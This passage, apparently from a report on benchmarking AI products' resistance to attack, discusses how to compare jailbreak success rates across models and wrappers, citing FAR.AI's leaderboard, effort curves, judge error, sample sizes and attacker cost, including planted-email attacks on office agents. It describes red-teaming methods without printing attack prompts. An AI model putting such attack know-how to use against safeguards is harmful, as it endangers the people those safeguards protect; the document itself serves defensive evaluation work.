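B has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than A in both wrappers. But the products on sale are A in X, with an ASR of 2%, and B in Y, with an ASR of 8%, so A looks four times as robust. This apparent lead comes from wrapper X. Moving A from X to Y raises its ASR tenfold, to 20%, and replacing A with B in Y then cuts the ASR by 60%, to 8%.

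How much more robust model B is than model A depends on the wrapper. B's advantage is one percentage point in wrapper X and 12 points in wrapper Y, because X stops most attacks before the model makes any difference. If B had scored 5% in wrapper X, A would have been more robust there and B more robust in Y, so even which model was more robust would have depended on the wrapper.

Swapping wrappers can also be unfair. A vendor may have written its system prompt for its own model or trained its filters on that model's answers, so another model might do worse in the same wrapper for reasons unrelated to its robustness. In the invented example, B does better than A even in the wrapper built for A, so this bias can't explain B's lead.

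### When nobody can take the product apart

Someone who can test only the two products on sale will see 2% and 8%, but would see the same figures if A were the better model and the wrappers were equally good. The tester can conclude that the first product was harder to attack in that setting on that date, which may be all a buyer needs. But the result doesn't predict what would happen if a vendor changed its model, or if the buyer put model B in its own wrapper.

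A company can sometimes partly separate the effect of the model from that of the rest of the product. It can build one wrapper and connect it to both vendors' APIs, or vary the parts it controls, such as the agent's permissions. It can also ask the vendors to switch off their filters, as the organisers of Gray Swan's 2026 competition did. If they refuse, the company is comparing each model together with any hidden filters in its API.

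In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published a comparison of this last kind, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team tested models from four developers through their APIs on 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. The team called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

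| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gaps are large enough to separate the top two from the bottom two under this threat model. They could come from weaker safety training in Grok and Gemini, weaker filters or both.

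### Equal effort or best effort?

Giving attackers the same resources for every product can conflict with adapting attacks to each one. Suppose testers allow 20 hours per product. That may be enough to try everything they know on a familiar kind of chatbot, but on a diffusion language model they might spend all 20 hours just getting an attack to run properly. If they instead continue until they run out of ideas, they could spend 20 hours on the chatbot and 200 on the diffusion model, and the two ASRs would then come from attacks with very different resources.

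A partial solution is to report success against effort. For each product, the tester plots

$$F(e)=\text{share of goals achieved with effort } e \text{ or less}$$

Testers can continue each attack for as long as they like and still compare the products at any level of effort that both tests reached. If one product's curve of attack success against effort is lower throughout that range, that product is more robust within it. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much effort the attacker can make. If nobody has achieved a goal after 200 hours, testers record the effort required as "more than 200 hours", because a longer attack might have succeeded.

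*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a curve like this for AI agents, measuring effort by the number of attack strategies tried. It also summarizes the curve by the area under it. The area can distinguish a product that fails on 60% of goals at the first strategy from one that reaches 60% only at the tenth. But two curves that cross can have the same area, so the area shouldn't replace the curve.

Other summary measures also have problems. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less weight to successes that take more steps, but someone has to decide how much less. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the attack success rate to get the effort per success, which depends on when testers give up. Suppose one goal in ten is achieved on the first try and the other nine are impossible. The result is 91 tries per success if testers stop after ten tries on each goal, but 901 if they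 stop after 100, even though the product and the attack are the same.

A fair comparison also needs a common unit for the attacker's effort. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests beat one that uses a fictional story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack had one. When each had at most five, the story attack led by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks given the same number of responses can still take different amounts of effort, because some use other models or a great deal of computing before they send anything to the target.

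It is worth reporting separately how many tries, how much money and how much expert time an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used expert time. It compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. The attacker's skill also affects the comparison. In FAR.AI's test, 3.5 times as many random attacks were universal on Grok as on Gemini, but only 1.7 times as many expert attacks were.

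Curves don't fully resolve the objection. Counting testers' hours leaves out the years of published research behind attacks on ordinary chatbots, so a new design's flat curve could become steep once someone publishes a good method. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar limit because it excluded methods that search for weaknesses by repeatedly querying the target. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

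Adapted attacks also need to be measured on goals that weren't used to develop them, or the success rate will partly reflect luck during development. CAISI held back tasks for this purpose. It also tried its hijacking attacks, which it had developed in a simulated workplace, in three other settings, including banking and travel. They worked there too, so their success didn't depend on details of the original tasks.

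### Judges, settings and refusals

For each product, people should label some responses that the judge flagged and some that it didn't. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 responses and people confirm all 20. They then check 200 of the other 980 and find no missed successes. Up to about 1.5% of the unflagged responses, or around 15, could still be successes, so the true ASR could be as high as about 3.5% instead of 2%. With enough labels, the tester can correct the ASR for the judge's error rates on that product.

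FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how hard it is to measure an automated judge's errors on robust products. People labelled 600 responses, and the judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks among them. The miss rates for Gemini and Grok were similar, at 25% and 23%. But the 200 responses from Anthropic and OpenAI models included no real jailbreaks, so nobody could estimate the miss rate for those companies. Timm and colleagues conclude that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models. This is probably right for the main result, since missing a quarter of successes would hardly turn hundreds of universal attacks into none. But the same errors would be a serious problem when comparing products with success rates of 2% and 4%. To estimate the miss rate for a robust product, testers could add responses they know are harmful, written in that product's style, and count how many the judge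 catches.

Recording the settings lets readers work out which way a difference might have biased the result. FAR.AI tested the models in two separate weeks and initially gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less reasoning than the others. According to Timm and colleagues, more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so this setting should have put these two models at a disadvantage, yet they did best. The limit on answer length also varied, from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens, but it may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers.

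All of FAR.AI's requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. A fair comparison must also measure utility. If one product has an ASR of 2% and completes 60% of legitimate tasks, and another has an ASR of 4% and completes 85%, neither is better on both measures. If the testers can tighten the second product's filters until it also completes 60%, they can compare ASRs at equal utility. Otherwise they should publish both figures for each product.

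### How many trials are enough?

For two products with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard formula gives the number of independent trials needed on each:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the products are equally robust, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). Distinguishing an ASR of 20% from 40% takes about 80 trials per product, 2% from 4% about 1,140, and 1% from 2% about 2,300, so robust products need much larger tests to detect a twofold gap. A trial is one complete attempt at a goal. If the ASR allows 100 tries per goal, all 100 count as one trial, so distinguishing 2% from 4% still takes about 1,140 goals.

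Using the same goals for both products can reduce the number of trials needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference goal by goal, which removes some of the noise because goals that are hard on one system tend to be hard on the other. If the two products' results have similar variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of trials. The attacks can differ between products as long as the goals match.

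Zero successes in $n$ independent trials puts an upper limit on an attack's true success rate, $p$. The chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero successes in 100 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but up to about 0.3% of such attack combinations could still be universal. With more than 100 million possible combinations, the test could have missed some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that finding one in any given area would cost at least $14,200. That minimum assumes the attacker uses their method and their collection of attacks, so a better method might cost less. The minimum is the same for both models, so it doesn't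 show which is more robust.

These calculations all assume independent trials, which rewordings of one attack are not. If the idea behind an attack fails, most of its rewordings will probably fail too. With $k$ rewordings of each attack and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, $n$ trials are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a tester runs 1,140 trials, using 20 wordings of each of 57 attacks. If the correlation $\rho$ between results for the same attack is 0.5, these trials give about as much information as 109 independent ones. With 570 attacks and two wordings of each, the same number of trials would be equivalent to 760 independent ones, so a tester learns more by inventing new attacks than by rewording old ones.

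On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error, so the questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The test measured ordinary performance, but attacks that share a technique, a scenario or an author raise the same problem. FAR.AI's cost estimates account for this by treating attacks that share techniques as partly the same.

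Comparing many products creates another source of error. Ten products make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every pair instead of only the pairs someone chooses to report.

### Can anyone compare a chatbot, an office agent and a car?

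A jailbreak, a planted email and a doctored road sign have no common unit of success, but they all cost the attacker something. One way to compare them is by the attacker's cost of causing a harm of stated severity. If an attack costs $D$ to develop, works for $m$ uses before someone blocks it, costs $u$ per use and causes the harm with probability $q$ each time, the cost per harm is

$$C=\frac{D/m+u}{q}$$

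In an invented example, two attacks each do $50,000 of damage when they succeed. An email attack on office agents costs $5,000 to develop and almost nothing to send, and it works 0.5% of the time over 1,000 uses, so each success costs the attacker about $1,000. A poster that fools cars costs $20,000 to develop and $100 to put up, and it works half the time at ten locations, so each success costs $4,200. The office agent is cheaper to attack even though its attack success rate is 100 times lower. If its vendor blocked the email after ten uses, the expected cost per success would rise to $100,000, and the car would be cheaper to attack.

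Such estimates are rough, and severity is partly a matter of judgement, such as how many leaked medical records are as bad as a broken leg. Testers should therefore publish their scale before they see the results. Chatbots are especially hard to assess because an attacker usually still has to act on a harmful answer before it causes harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) deals with this by simulating how likely attackers are to succeed as they spend more time, with and without safeguards. The simulation also includes the number of attempts, the damage from each success, and the date when someone releases a universal jailbreak, after which attackers progress as if the safeguards were gone.

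The alternative is to publish a profile for each product, with separate results for each harm and kind of attacker. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for combining several tests into customised assessments, and is meant to suit everything from statistical models to agents. A profile preserves differences that a league table would hide, though it doesn't produce a winner. FAR.AI's random attacks included no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a buyer worried only about biological weapons would see a four-way tie on that test. Results can also vary greatly within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the speaker's team took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak recent models from different companies, but only about ten minutes for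 less protected kinds of request.

For embedded vision, a profile could include the worst cases as well as the average. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of a network's training pictures, choosing ones that small changes were likely to affect. After adversarial training, they tested how often a permitted change made the network give a mislabelled picture its original label. This worked on 91% of the mislabelled pictures that the network had learned, while the ordinary attack success rate was 37%. They report the size of the change needed separately from the share of pictures affected, because a few very fragile pictures and many slightly fragile ones are different problems. The 91% doesn't estimate the risk for ordinary pictures, because they chose the mislabelled ones to be easy to attack. The audit also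 requires control over the network's training, so a car maker could ask its supplier to run it but couldn't run it on a finished camera.
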